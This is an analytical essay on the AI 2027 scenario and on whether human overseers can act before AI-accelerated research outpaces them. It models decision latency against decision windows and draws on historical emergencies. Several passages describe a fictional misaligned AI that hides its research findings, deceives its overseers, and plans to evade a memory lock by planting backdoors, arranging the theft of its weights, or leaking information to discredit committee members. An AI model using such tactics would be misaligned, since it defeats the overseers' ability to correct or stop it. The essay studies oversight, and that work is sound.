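AI 2027 doesn't show how close the committee came to being late, because it never states how often the committee meets or how much notice the members need. The story's dates are also loose. The November chapter attributes Agent-5's success with the committee partly to the members having decided "months ago" that things were probably fine, but they decided this in October, at most two months earlier and possibly only a few weeks. Similarly, the April chapter describes what OpenBrain learned after "months of testing" Agent-3, which it had built in March. These may be slips, or the chapters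 may include slightly later events. Either way, the scenario can't support an estimate of the overseers' delay accurate to within a week or two, and at a multiplier of 50, two weeks equal almost two years of research.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, because of public pressure and its own members' fears. Agent-4 keeps running at first, but OpenBrain locks the memory bank through which half a million copies had been sharing their thoughts. The copies now have to message each other in English, and weaker models can read everything they send. The alignment team searches the messages for lies, which it uses to train a lie detector. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it about five times the expertise it had before.

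The researchers then take copies of Agent-4 frozen one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolate them from each other, and ask each the same questions about its past research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated to explain, but their stories conflict under detailed questioning. The team works out from the contradictions that Agent-4 has been hiding its discoveries in interpretability, and OpenBrain finally shuts it down. According to a note, the company's leadership needed this much evidence to be convinced, while most people would have needed far less.

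All of this happens in October, as does the training of Safer-1, a less capable model that reasons in plain English. The evidence that the executives lacked in September therefore took less than a month to collect. They could have locked the memory in September without being certain that Agent-4 was misaligned, and the restriction would have helped them find out whether it was.

Research continues during the slowdown, but at a lower speed. Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20, compared with Agent-4's 70, so the overseers miss about twelve days of research time during a night away from the office instead of six weeks. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but researchers can read its reasoning and would notice it plotting.

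OpenBrain loses its lead by the end of the year and regains a narrow one by February, when Safer-3 reaches a multiplier of 200 and DeepCent's system 150. Safer-3 tells the President he can hold back, race hard, or make a deal that would leave more time for caution, and he chooses to race. In April 2028, Safer-4 is far more intelligent than the best humans in every field, and AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe. Some alignment researchers beg for longer to check, but "there is no more time", because DeepCent is close behind and the US has to win. The shortage of time in April results partly from the President's choice in February. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, and the good ending depends on a safety argument that its overseers couldn't fully check.

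### Could Agent-4 have prevented the memory lock?

The slowdown ending works only if OpenBrain can restrict Agent-4 before Agent-4 can respond. When a reader doubted online that it could, Kokotajlo called this a good objection, but said he had considered it and decided against changing the story. He thought Agent-4 might be excellent at AI research but not good enough at company politics to get the outcome it wanted. If it could sway the committee, the story would follow the race ending, so he suggested treating the objection as a reason to find the slowdown ending less plausible. He also hoped the committee members would be smart enough to decide out of Agent-4's sight and lock the memory before it heard of the decision. Trying to escape or hack the datacentres earlier would have been very risky for Agent-4.

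The reader answered that waiting was risky for Agent-4 too, and that it had safer options. It could have planted a hidden way out of the network, let a competitor steal its weights in a way it could deny, or leaked damaging information about committee members who favoured caution. The reader also doubted that engineers could plan, write and test the memory lock without Agent-4 noticing, since it was in charge of the company's cybersecurity. If the work took a day, each copy would have the equivalent of 50 days to think of a response.

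Kokotajlo accepted that these strategies were plausible, though he thought the first two might be riskier for Agent-4 than the third. None had come up in the group's tabletop exercises, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He called this the best objection the group had received so far.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, the later scenario, includes one of these strategies. Agent-4 makes contingency plans in September and carries them out once the researchers circulate their memo. It lets the next Chinese attempt to steal its weights succeed and hides the evidence. When OpenBrain locks Agent-4's memory after the leak, DeepCent already has a copy of Agent-4. The American government then reacts somewhat more competently than in the original story. It has Agent-4 and a rival company's AI test each other for about a week, and the President orders OpenBrain to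 shut Agent-4 down before the end of October. But the order can't undo the theft, which nobody in the US has noticed.

The roughly ten days between the memo and the leak give each copy of Agent-4 the equivalent of well over a year to plan, at the original scenario's thinking speed. Quicker meetings would shorten that period, but Agent-4 has its plans ready before the memo circulates. The overseers would therefore also need to hide their suspicions from it, even though in AI 2027 they use AI to gather the evidence and run the network.

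### Slowness, secrecy and unwillingness

In a note to the February section, the AI Futures Project explains that neither Congress nor the courts can stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and "too out of the loop". Most of the delays elsewhere in the story have the same causes. A delay comes from slowness when people know about a problem and want to act but need time, from secrecy when the people who might act don't know about it, and from unwillingness when they know and could act but choose not to.

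Slowness explains few of the decisions in the table. It best explains the clearances, and it partly explains the February security rules. Slowness matters more in daily supervision. If a team needs three days to check one day of Agent-3's work, its backlog grows by two days of checking every day. This happens however often the executives meet, and faster research makes it worse.

Secrecy keeps Congress from hearing about OpenBrain's most advanced systems until October, nine months after a few dozen officials learn what Agent-2 can do. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's allies are in a similar position for most of the year. Once the secret is out, Congress issues subpoenas, the White House creates the committee and the committee votes, all within October. In the scenario, secrecy therefore delays the overseers more than slow procedures do. The AI Futures Project imagined these responses,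 and real institutions could well take longer.

Unwillingness is the most common reason the overseers don't intervene. It explains why the President didn't nationalise OpenBrain in February and refused to slow it in July, why there was no interest in a treaty in August, and why the executives kept Agent-4 running in September. In the race ending, it also explains the committee's vote and the refusal of China's offer in November. In each case the people in charge knew enough to consider the question, and did. They feared losing to China or didn't find the evidence strong enough. Another meeting would not have changed their minds unless it had produced new evidence or a way to slow both countries at once.

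Most officials, academics and journalists underestimate AI throughout 2027, partly because they can't see the latest systems and partly because descriptions of them sound like science fiction. Even the White House, which is the best informed, is repeatedly surprised. People need time to believe what they have heard, and this delay does more harm as research speeds up. An official whose beliefs are two months out of date is missing six months of research time in January and about eight years in September.

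People in power can also benefit from claiming that others would be too slow. In September 2028, late in the slowdown ending, the Vice President is running for president, and his opponent argues that Congress should control the AIs instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President replies that Congress would be "much too slow" while things are still moving so fast, and most of the public accepts this. By then the US and China have had a treaty for two months, and the arms build-up has slowed. Congress has also passed payments for workers who lost their jobs to AI. The committee includes the President and several of his allies, but the Vice President describes it to voters as a group of national security experts and technocrats.

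## Decision windows and the argument that oversight must fail

The concerned researchers begin their October 2027 briefing to the Oversight Committee by arguing that everything is moving too fast, with years of progress happening in weeks. Their opponents don't dispute this. A year later, the Vice President objects to control by Congress on similar grounds. The researchers and the Vice President both claim that research has become too fast for a group of people to supervise.

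### Where the idea comes from

The idea predates AI 2027. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people's ability to respond to such an explosion would depend on its speed. If the step from human-level AI to superintelligence took decades or centuries, governments would have time to adapt. If it took minutes, hours or days, nobody would have time to deliberate, and the outcome would depend on earlier preparations. If it took months or years, people could respond, but they would have little time to analyse the situation or agree on a plan. They would also have to rely on existing institutions, because new ones take too long to build.

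AI 2027 falls in this middle range, with nine months between the superhuman coder and artificial superintelligence. In the scenario, the White House relies on an existing defence contract, much as Bostrom expected.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In this scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

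MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but human thought, conversation and learning do not, and many institutions keep to their fixed schedules. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. They compare a tenfold asymmetric speed-up to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At fifty times normal speed, people would be awake for 20 minutes a day. Their speed-up covers technology in general, but OpenBrain's multiplier covers only progress in AI algorithms, so the 20 minutes apply only to the people supervising OpenBrain.

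Robert Kennedy thought that the President's advisers could have decided within a day, but that they would have chosen worse. Overseers who hurry to meet a deadline may likewise decide in time but choose worse.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) made the case to policymakers. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Tom Davidson. They cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r, the returns to research effort, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed at that level once AI did all the research, and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This acceleration is radical,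 but much slower than the one in AI 2027, where the multiplier rises tenfold between August and November.

Some researchers who once expected a gradual takeoff have become more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, one of them, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

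Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare in advance and activate those preparations as evidence comes in, because progress would outpace normal policymaking. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about the fastest takeoffs, as did MacAskill and Moorhouse about a scenario in which a century's progress happens in a decade. The claim that oversight must fail is stronger than these conclusions and needs more premises.

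### Latency and window

Decision latency, L, is the calendar time from the first warning sign to an enforced decision. It has five parts:

L = time to notice + time to escalate + time to convene + time to deliberate + time to enforce.

In the case of Agent-4, someone has to see a pattern in the test results and probe readings. The researchers have to get their memo to people with authority, who have to meet and decide. Finally, engineers have to lock the shared memory. A committee that debates for an hour can still have a latency of several weeks if the memo takes that long to reach it.

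The decision window, W, is the calendar time from the first usable evidence to the last moment a decision can change the outcome. If the first warning sign is good enough to act on, L and W start at the same moment, and the overseers are in time only if L is less than W.

Suppose that a dangerous step is R years of research time away when the evidence appears. At a constant multiplier m, the window is

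W = R ÷ m.

The table uses R = 4 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate of how long humans alone would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, assuming there is a gap between the two. The last column assumes the multiplier keeps doubling every two months, which is roughly OpenBrain's rate in 2027.

| m when the evidence appears | W if m stays constant | W if m doubles every two months |
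| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 9.6 months | 4.2 months |
| 25 | 58 days | 45 days |
| 50 | 29 days | 25 days |
| 250 | 5.8 days | 5.7 days |

If the multiplier m is constant, the overseers decide in time as long as m is below R ÷ L. If the danger is four years of research away (R = 4 years), a committee that needs three months can cope with a multiplier of up to 16, one that needs a month with up to 48, and one that needs two weeks with up to 104. At that distance, OpenBrain's multiplier of 50 in September 2027 is slightly too high for a committee that needs a month.

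These thresholds also show when the top speed of research matters. In AI 2027 the multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035, but Kokotajlo and Lifland are very uncertain where it would stop rising and think the story would go much the same if it stopped at 1,000. Overseers who need a month would have just enough time if it stopped at 40, but less than two days if it stopped at either 1,000 or 1,000,000.

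In practice, overseers would not know R. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent range for the four-year estimate runs from 1.5 to 10 years, so at a constant multiplier of 5 the window could last from about three and a half months to two years. If the first superhuman coder is also a superhuman researcher, R is zero, and overseers who had waited for the first system before preparing for the second would have no window.

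### What a rising multiplier changes

A rising multiplier shortens long windows the most. At a starting multiplier of 5, steady doubling removes more than half of the 9.6 months. At 50 it removes only four days of 29, because the multiplier has little time to grow before the window closes. If the multiplier doubles every d months and R is in months, the window is

W = (d ÷ ln 2) × ln(1 + (R × ln 2) ÷ (m × d)).

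In the first row of the table, d is 2, R is 48 and m is 5, which gives 4.2 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own method, which ties the multiplier to progress rather than the date, gives a similar 4.8 months.

The research is also concentrated towards the end. In the 4.2-month case, the first two years' worth takes 2.8 months and the second two years' worth takes 1.4. If overseers track progress carefully and plan to convene halfway through the research, they would expect another 2.8 months based on the pace so far, but they have six weeks. An official who calculates the window from this month's multiplier also overestimates the time left, and does so while the window still looks comfortably long.

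In some models of an intelligence explosion, progress becomes infinite by a particular date, which would reduce the decision window to zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that such growth is harder to achieve than recent models based on economics suggest. It requires the generation time, which is the time AI takes to help build the next, better generation of AI, to fall rapidly towards zero. Otherwise, progress can still grow faster than exponentially, but it never becomes infinite by a fixed date. If a dangerous step requires a new generation of AI, the decision window is at least as long as the time needed to build that generation.

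### The argument in five premises

The full argument that oversight must fail runs as follows:

1. AI makes AI research much faster.
2. The overseers' latency does not shrink in step.
3. Dangerous steps come after a certain amount of research, whatever the date.
4. Research continues while the overseers deliberate.
5. Nobody can repair the damage from a late decision.

Together these imply that once m exceeds R ÷ L, overseers who start responding when the evidence appears will decide after the dangerous step and be unable to undo it. The conclusion does not cover overseers who decided beforehand how to respond to a particular warning. They have already convened and deliberated, so L includes only the time to notice, escalate and enforce. The argument also does not imply that faster overseers would succeed. In AI 2027 the committee votes before Agent-5 exists, so L is less than W, but oversight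 still fails in the race ending.

The premise that research becomes much faster has the largest literature and is still unsettled. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on automating AI research in July 2025. CSET describes some observers as expecting a rapid acceleration that would leave people less able to understand and control AI, and others as seeing a mundane extension of existing software tools. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. The argument about oversight does not require an explosion, however. If research runs more than 4 times as fast, a danger that was four years away at the normal pace arrives in less than a year, too soon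 for a government that needs a year to act.

The argument works as long as latency falls more slowly than the multiplier rises. Overseers who take 60 days to decide at a multiplier of 5 would have to decide in 6 days at a multiplier of 50 to miss no more research. How quickly real institutions decide is an empirical question, and some parts of L are easier to shorten than others. In AI 2027's February chapter, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic spots the theft of Agent-2's weights and alerts OpenBrain's leaders, who tell the White House. AI could do most of the noticing and escalating at that speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent advisers might help significantly with deliberation too, though people would still have to think the advice through and institutions would still have their schedules. The overseers would also have to trust the adviser, and in Agent-4's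 case they are still trying to decide whether they can.

Countermeasures can speed up along with the danger in some fields but not in others. Chan and colleagues expect both cyberattacks and cyberdefence to move at the speed of AI, so defenders might keep up. AI could design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into one person at a time.

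The premise that danger comes with progress rather than with the calendar is only partly true. A dangerous step may also need some time that faster research cannot shorten. If this is C, the window becomes

W = R ÷ m + C.

Training runs can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If a dangerous system needed four years of research and then a three-month training run, the window at a multiplier of 50 would be four months instead of one, and even at 2,000 it would be just over three. Companies can reduce C by continually improving the same model, as OpenBrain does from January 2027, or by finding more efficient ways to train. It is unclear how much either method can reduce it. Persuading people also takes calendar time. Agent-5 needs months to gain influence across government, although it could do years of research in a day.

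Events can also happen too quickly in calendar time for overseers to respond. The active part of the Agent-2 theft takes less than two hours, so no committee could have met in time even if AI research had been moving at its ordinary pace.

The people in charge can decide whether research continues while they deliberate. If they halt it at the first warning, research uses up the window only until the halt takes effect. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper, recommends building the option to shut down high-stakes experiments. It also recommends limiting how fast capabilities grow, which would keep the window longer by holding m down.

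### A mistake that can be undone and one that cannot

The release of Agent-3-mini in July 2027 tests the premise that nobody can repair a late decision. The government believes terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. OpenBrain relies on keeping the model on its own servers, where the model resists misuse.

Suppose this resistance turns out to be weaker than OpenBrain thought, and the company withdraws the model 20 days too late. People can misuse the model during those 20 days, and they keep whatever they learn from it. A late decision is still worth making, because cutting off access stops the misuse, and stopping it on day 20 leads to less harm than stopping it on day 40.

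If someone steals the weights, withdrawing the model does nothing about the stolen copy, which the thieves can retrain to help with biological weapons, as an outside evaluator did. It then makes no difference whether OpenBrain's executives meet the next morning or three months later, because the decision that could have helped was about security and had to be made before the theft.

Faster research makes both reversible and irreversible mistakes worse. Each day of delay in correcting a reversible mistake adds more research to check or throw away. At a multiplier of 50, a company that spends 20 days building on a flawed system has almost three years' worth. If the mistake is irreversible, faster research brings forward the date after which no decision helps.

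By this test, keeping Agent-4 in September is a reversible mistake, since OpenBrain undoes it in the slowdown ending, though it temporarily loses its lead. The premise is therefore false for that decision. It becomes true for the November decision to deploy Agent-5 only around the end of the year, since people could probably still have switched Agent-5 off in December. A window that ended with Agent-5's deployment would therefore be about a month too short.

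Overseers may not be able to tell whether a mistake is reversible. In the AI Futures Project's later retelling, DeepCent's hidden copy of Agent-4 survives the President's order to shut the system down. Chan and colleagues describe another hidden danger, in which a misaligned AI "poisons" the development of its successors. Shutting down the old system would not remove what it had built into the new one. They also warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure, in networks that are hard to contain. Cases like these give overseers a reason to treat a mistake as irreversible when they are unsure, but they don't make every late decision useless.

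### Timing and the other ways to fail

Overseers can also fail because they have too much to read, can't judge what they read, or don't want to act. Fast research makes all three problems more likely, so it is easy to blame them on a lack of time.

Suppose a committee meets every hour, day and night, and can halt any system at once, but its members understand nothing about AI. At a multiplier of 50, research advances by about two days between meetings. Even at 2,000, a danger four years of research away would take more than 17 hours to arrive, so the committee would meet at least 17 times before then and could act in time. But its members can't tell an honest system from a scheming one, so they either guess or do what the AI recommends. Meeting every half hour would not help them. A pause would help only if they used it to learn about AI or to bring in people who already understood it.

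Suppose a committee meets once a month, recognises a dangerous system as soon as it sees the evidence, decides in a single sitting and has its decision carried out immediately. If the danger is again four years of research away, and evidence is equally likely to appear on any day of the month, the next meeting always comes in time at a constant multiplier of 25. It does so about 96 per cent of the time at 50, about half the time at 100, and about a fifth of the time at 250. This committee fails only because of timing, and letting any member call an emergency meeting would solve most of its problem.

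In the race ending, the Oversight Committee comes to resemble the hourly committee once Agent-5 controls what its members see. Real overseers could lose their judgement more gradually. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunities and expertise to find and fix problems. This could happen even if automated research went no faster than human research.

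Having too much to read is at first a separate problem from timing, but a backlog can delay the discovery of a warning sign. Suppose again that the safety team needs three days to check one day of Agent-3's work, and that it checks everything in order. It finishes checking the thirtieth day's work on day 90, so a warning sign that appears on day 30 goes unnoticed for about 60 days. That is longer than the whole 58-day window at a multiplier of 25. The team could keep up by checking only a third of the work, but it would then miss any sign in the other two-thirds. In AI 2027, Agent-2 does much of the checking, which makes the workload manageable but leaves a less capable system judging a more capable one.

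One way to separate these problems is to imagine that all research stops at the first warning and the overseers get an extra year. The wise monthly committee now succeeds every time. The team with the backlog catches up, but falls behind again when research restarts. The hourly committee does no better unless somebody teaches it. Overseers who understand the evidence but don't want to act on it will probably vote the same way a year later, unless the pause also removes their reason for continuing, such as the fear that a rival will overtake them.

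The October vote on Agent-4 is a mixed case. In the race ending, some members of the majority fear DeepCent, and a year's delay for OpenBrain alone would make that fear worse. Others find the evidence inconclusive, and more time might well have changed their votes if somebody had used it to run the tests that expose Agent-4 in the slowdown ending.

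## How fast institutions decide in emergencies

The argument that oversight must fail depends on overseers' decision times falling more slowly than the multiplier rises. But institutions have sometimes decided very quickly. Official investigators have reconstructed four emergencies in enough detail to show how the time was spent.

| Emergency | First warning | Decision | Latency | Longest part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
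| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 8:24 am: a hijacker speaks on the radio | About 9:45 am: land all aircraft | 80 minutes | Noticing that there were several hijackings |
| Failure of Silicon Valley Bank | Late 2021: supervisors find weaknesses | 10 to 12 March 2023: close the bank, protect all deposits | About 16 months | Deliberating, and making the bank fix known problems |
| Flash crash of 6 May 2010 | 2:32 pm: a very large sale begins | 2:45:28 pm: halt trading in one contract | 13 minutes | Noticing |
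| Covid-19 in England | End of January 2020: first confirmed cases | 23 March 2020: lockdown | Just over 7 weeks | Convening the people in charge |

The starting points are judgements made with hindsight, and a later one would shorten the latency.

### Landing every aircraft

At 8:24 on 11 September 2001, a hijacker on American Airlines Flight 11 said "We have some planes" over the radio. The air traffic controller in Boston could not make out the words, so his manager had a specialist listen to the tape. The 9/11 Commission staff statement *Improvising a Homeland Defense* reports that Boston did not confirm to the national Command Center that the hijacker had said "planes", plural, until 9:05. By then, hijacked aircraft had hit both towers of the World Trade Center. It had taken about 40 minutes to recognise that there was more than one hijacking.

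Some of that delay happened because people were busy with the first hijacking. At about 8:55, a manager in New York tried to report a second one to the regional managers, who were discussing Flight 11 and "refused to be disturbed".

Once controllers understood the situation, they acted quickly. New York closed its airspace at 9:05, two minutes after the second crash, and Boston stopped departures in its area. AIN (2007), an aviation news outlet, dates the nationwide ban on take-offs to 9:26. At 9:42 the Command Center learned from news reports that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, its national operations manager, who was on his first day in the job, then ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later gave the time of the order as 9:45, about three minutes after the Command Center learned of the Pentagon crash.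 The 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the inquiry's report, calls the order unprecedented and says that about 4,500 aircraft soon landed without incident.

Nobody had ordered all aircraft to land before, but pilots and controllers land aircraft every day. A plan already existed for sending fighters after a hijacked aircraft, but it worked much worse. It required approval from several levels of the FAA and the Defense Department, and it assumed that the fighters would follow five miles behind an aircraft that was easy to find. Controllers in Boston skipped the chain of command and called the air defence sector directly, and a general told the sector's commander to launch the fighters and get permission later. Even so, the military had only nine minutes' notice before the first crash. The fighters took off after it with no target, because the hijackers had switched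 off the device that identified the aircraft. Quick approval is of little use if nobody can find what they need to stop. The President has the same problem with the stolen copy of Agent-4 in the AI Futures Project's later scenario.

The September 11 landing order shows that an official can make an enormous decision in minutes. By then, however, three of the four hijacked aircraft had already hit their targets, and that damage made the decision easy.

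### A bank run and a weekend

Silicon Valley Bank announced on Wednesday 8 March 2023 that it had sold securities at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). By Sunday evening the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury had agreed to protect all the bank's deposits, including those above the normal insurance limit.

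Congress had written the procedure for this into law decades earlier. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve each have to recommend the extra protection by a two-thirds majority, and the Treasury Secretary has to approve it after consulting the President. Officials therefore knew whom to call and what those people could authorise. They also had a weekend to deliberate, and the situation changed little during it because closing the bank had stopped the withdrawals and most of the financial system was shut until Monday. OpenBrain's AIs work through weekends, so its overseers would have to create such a break themselves.

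The supervisors had much longer to prevent the failure. In late 2021 they told the bank about weaknesses in its liquidity management, which is how it makes sure it has enough cash for depositors who want their money. The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its supervision of the bank from 2017 to 8 March 2023, the day before the run, and found that supervisors had identified risks but had not done enough to make the bank fix them in time. One cause it listed was an approach that "emphasized consensus and the continued accumulation of evidence" while the bank deteriorated.

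The Federal Reserve helped decide on an emergency rescue in a weekend after spending about 16 months on the problems that led to it. Repairing a bank's finances takes longer than guaranteeing its deposits, but the slower task is more like the one the overseers face with Agent-4. The bank's supervisors had real but arguable warnings about an organisation that was still growing, and they could always justify waiting for more evidence.

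### A five-second halt

In the flash crash, a computer made a much faster decision by following a rule. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account by the two American market regulators. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. Its program set the pace of selling at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. By 2:45:28 the price had fallen 5.1 per cent, and buyers were offering to take less than 1 per cent as many contracts as at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they were nearly back to where they had started.

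The exchange had chosen the trigger and the length of the pause in advance, so nobody had to meet to approve it. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade (IFM, 2011). The pause also didn't require anyone to understand what was happening. A halt that depended on a diagnosis would have been useless, because the regulators didn't publish their explanation until 30 September, almost five months later.

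The pause lasted five seconds, which is a long time for trading programs that react in milliseconds, and buyers were willing to return at the lower price. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a big news event. A halt for Agent-4 would have to last long enough for a group of people to think, rather than a trading program.

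The pause also covered only one contract. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. The market-wide halts never took effect, as Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. They could repair much of the damage because they control the record of trades, whereas OpenBrain could not cancel a theft of Agent-4's weights.

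### The cost of a week

Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown began on 23 March 2020. Hallett (2025), who examined the government's decisions for the official inquiry, found in *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* that locking down a week earlier, on 16 March, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England. Tanner (2025) reports in *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* that this was 48 per cent of the deaths in the first wave.

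If infections double every three and a half days, a week's delay quadruples them. The estimated effect on deaths is smaller. If acting a week earlier would have cut deaths by 48 per cent, the delay almost doubled them (100 ÷ 52 = 1.9). A likely reason is that the government had been advising people to avoid unnecessary contact since 16 March, so infections were already growing more slowly when it made staying at home compulsory. Partial measures can reduce the harm from a late decision even if they don't solve the problem.

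The estimate comes from modelling, and some critics reject it. A writer in UnHerd cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3 per cent on average. If that is right, locking down a week late caused far fewer deaths than estimated. The finding about how slowly the government reacted does not depend on the number of deaths.

Most of that delay came before anyone was debating when to lock down. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that the inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month". Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, chaired no meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, and activity slowed during the school half-term break. Ministers knew about the virus but "failed to appreciate the scale of the threat" (Ireland, 2025, *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*). Taking the problem seriously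 in February could have saved weeks, compared with several days from quicker meetings in mid-March.

Even a late decision was worth making in the pandemic, though each day of delay made the outcome worse. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 "undoubtedly saved lives". With an AI that might escape or take control of its overseers' information, however, there may be a day after which action is pointless.

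### Fast and slow companies

In an emergency, the harm is often obvious by the time anyone acts, so emergencies may make institutions look better at deciding quickly than they usually are. Eisenhardt (1989) studied decisions that no disaster had forced in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*. In 1984 and 1985, she and her colleagues interviewed the whole top management team at each of eight microcomputer firms, 53 people in all. They asked about facts and events rather than opinions, and combined the answers into a timeline for each of ten decisions, such as whether to launch a product or change strategy. They timed each decision from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to the firm's commitment to act. The times therefore cover convening and deliberating, but not enforcement or most of the noticing.

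Four firms took between six weeks and four months, and the other four between six and eighteen months. Eisenhardt gives the averages as 2.8 and 14 months. (The durations she lists average 2.4 and 12, but the ratio is still five.)

Eisenhardt found that the fast firms used as much information as the slow ones, and often more, although earlier researchers had argued that people decide faster by considering less. The fast firms' information was mostly about the present, such as orders, cash, stock and engineering progress, which they tracked daily or weekly. The slow firms paid less attention to such figures, and one of them, which Eisenhardt calls Omicron, spent about six months forecasting technical trends. Omicron took eighteen months to change its strategy. Triumph, one of the fast firms, changed its strategy in six weeks, and in the same period chose a new product and rewrote its budget.

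The fast teams also compared several options at once. One firm quickly signed with its second choice of partner when its first choice withdrew from negotiations. The fast teams tried to reach agreement, but the chief executive decided if they couldn't. An executive at a slow firm that waited for consensus complained that this approach "essentially gave everyone veto power", which is similar to the Federal Reserve's criticism of its own supervisors.

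The slow firms were mostly the ones that rushed. When Omicron's board demanded a strategy, the chief executive dropped a colleague's plan overnight and chose his own idea, which he had never discussed within the firm. Overseers who spend most of their available time waiting may end up deciding the same way.

Eisenhardt based her hypotheses on the same eight firms she used to support them, so the study is not an independent test. The fast firms generally performed better afterwards, but she calls this evidence "tenuous" because many other things affect a company's performance. The results do suggest that a team can decide about five times faster than its competitors without considering less information.

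Deciding five times faster might not be enough for OpenBrain's overseers. The quickest decision in the study took six weeks. At a research speed multiplier of 50, a danger that is four years of research away at normal speed would arrive in 29 days.

### Why a warning about Agent-4 is harder to act on

In the fastest of these emergency decisions, someone already had the authority to act or had set up a machine to act automatically. The signal was hard to dispute, and the people or machines involved could already carry out the action. OpenBrain's overseers have some of these advantages and could have had more.

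The safety team's lack of authority is the easiest problem to fix. The team sees the warning signs first but can only make recommendations. The controllers in New York did not need the Command Center's permission to close their airspace, and OpenBrain could have given its safety team similar power to impose a short suspension.

An emergency shutdown would need more preparation than it gets in AI 2027, where nobody rehearses one. Because Agent-4 runs so much of the company, engineers would have to know in advance which services would fail without it. Drills could reveal this, but Agent-4 might also learn from them what its overseers were planning.

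Getting a clear signal is the hardest part. Suppose that the committee starts with a 20 per cent chance that Agent-4 is scheming, and that a test flags 90 per cent of scheming systems and 30 per cent of honest ones. If the tests' errors are independent, one positive result raises the chance to 43 per cent, a second to 69 per cent and a third to 87 per cent. Sensible people could easily disagree after the first result. If each test takes a week, three tests take 21 of the 29 days.

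Real tests might be less informative because several may share a weakness, especially if the same AI designs them all, and because a scheming system would try to pass them. A plane crash or a bank run is hard to mistake for anything else, but Agent-4 has a reason to keep the evidence against it ambiguous. Overseers who wait for unmistakable evidence may get it only when Agent-4 does what they wanted to prevent.

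They could instead follow the exchange's example and halt when a measurement crosses a set threshold, before anyone can explain why it did. In the example above, a committee that suspended every system after one positive result would be wrong 57 per cent of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much disruption a short suspension causes, and it could be reasonable if the alternative was irreversible.

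### AI advisers

AI might also help the overseers decide faster. Software that searches recordings might have found the word "planes" on the Boston tape in much less than 40 minutes, if the sound was clear enough. An AI adviser could give a committee current figures, several options to compare and a fallback for each, all of which Eisenhardt's fast firms had. It could draft the order to suspend Agent-4 and list the services that would stop working. It could also run practice emergencies.

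The benefit would depend on which steps take the most time. Suppose a decision takes 30 days: 15 for noticing and escalating, 3 for convening, 10 for deliberating and 2 for enforcing. If AI cuts deliberation to 2 days, the total falls to 22. For a danger four years of research away, the committee could then act in time at a constant research-speed multiplier of up to about 66, rather than 48. If AI also cuts noticing and escalating to one day, the total falls to 8 days and the limit rises to over 180. In the four emergencies, most of the time had passed before the final decision. More advice might not have helped the bank's supervisors, who already knew about its problems, unless it had persuaded them to stop gathering evidence.

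Advice speeds up a decision only if people trust it. In Eisenhardt's study, the chief executive of every fast team relied on at least one experienced counsellor, often an old colleague. When Triumph's new chief executive found nobody suitable in the firm, he hired a consultant he had known for about 15 years. Eisenhardt thought such counsellors were especially trustworthy because many had already achieved their career ambitions and had little to gain.

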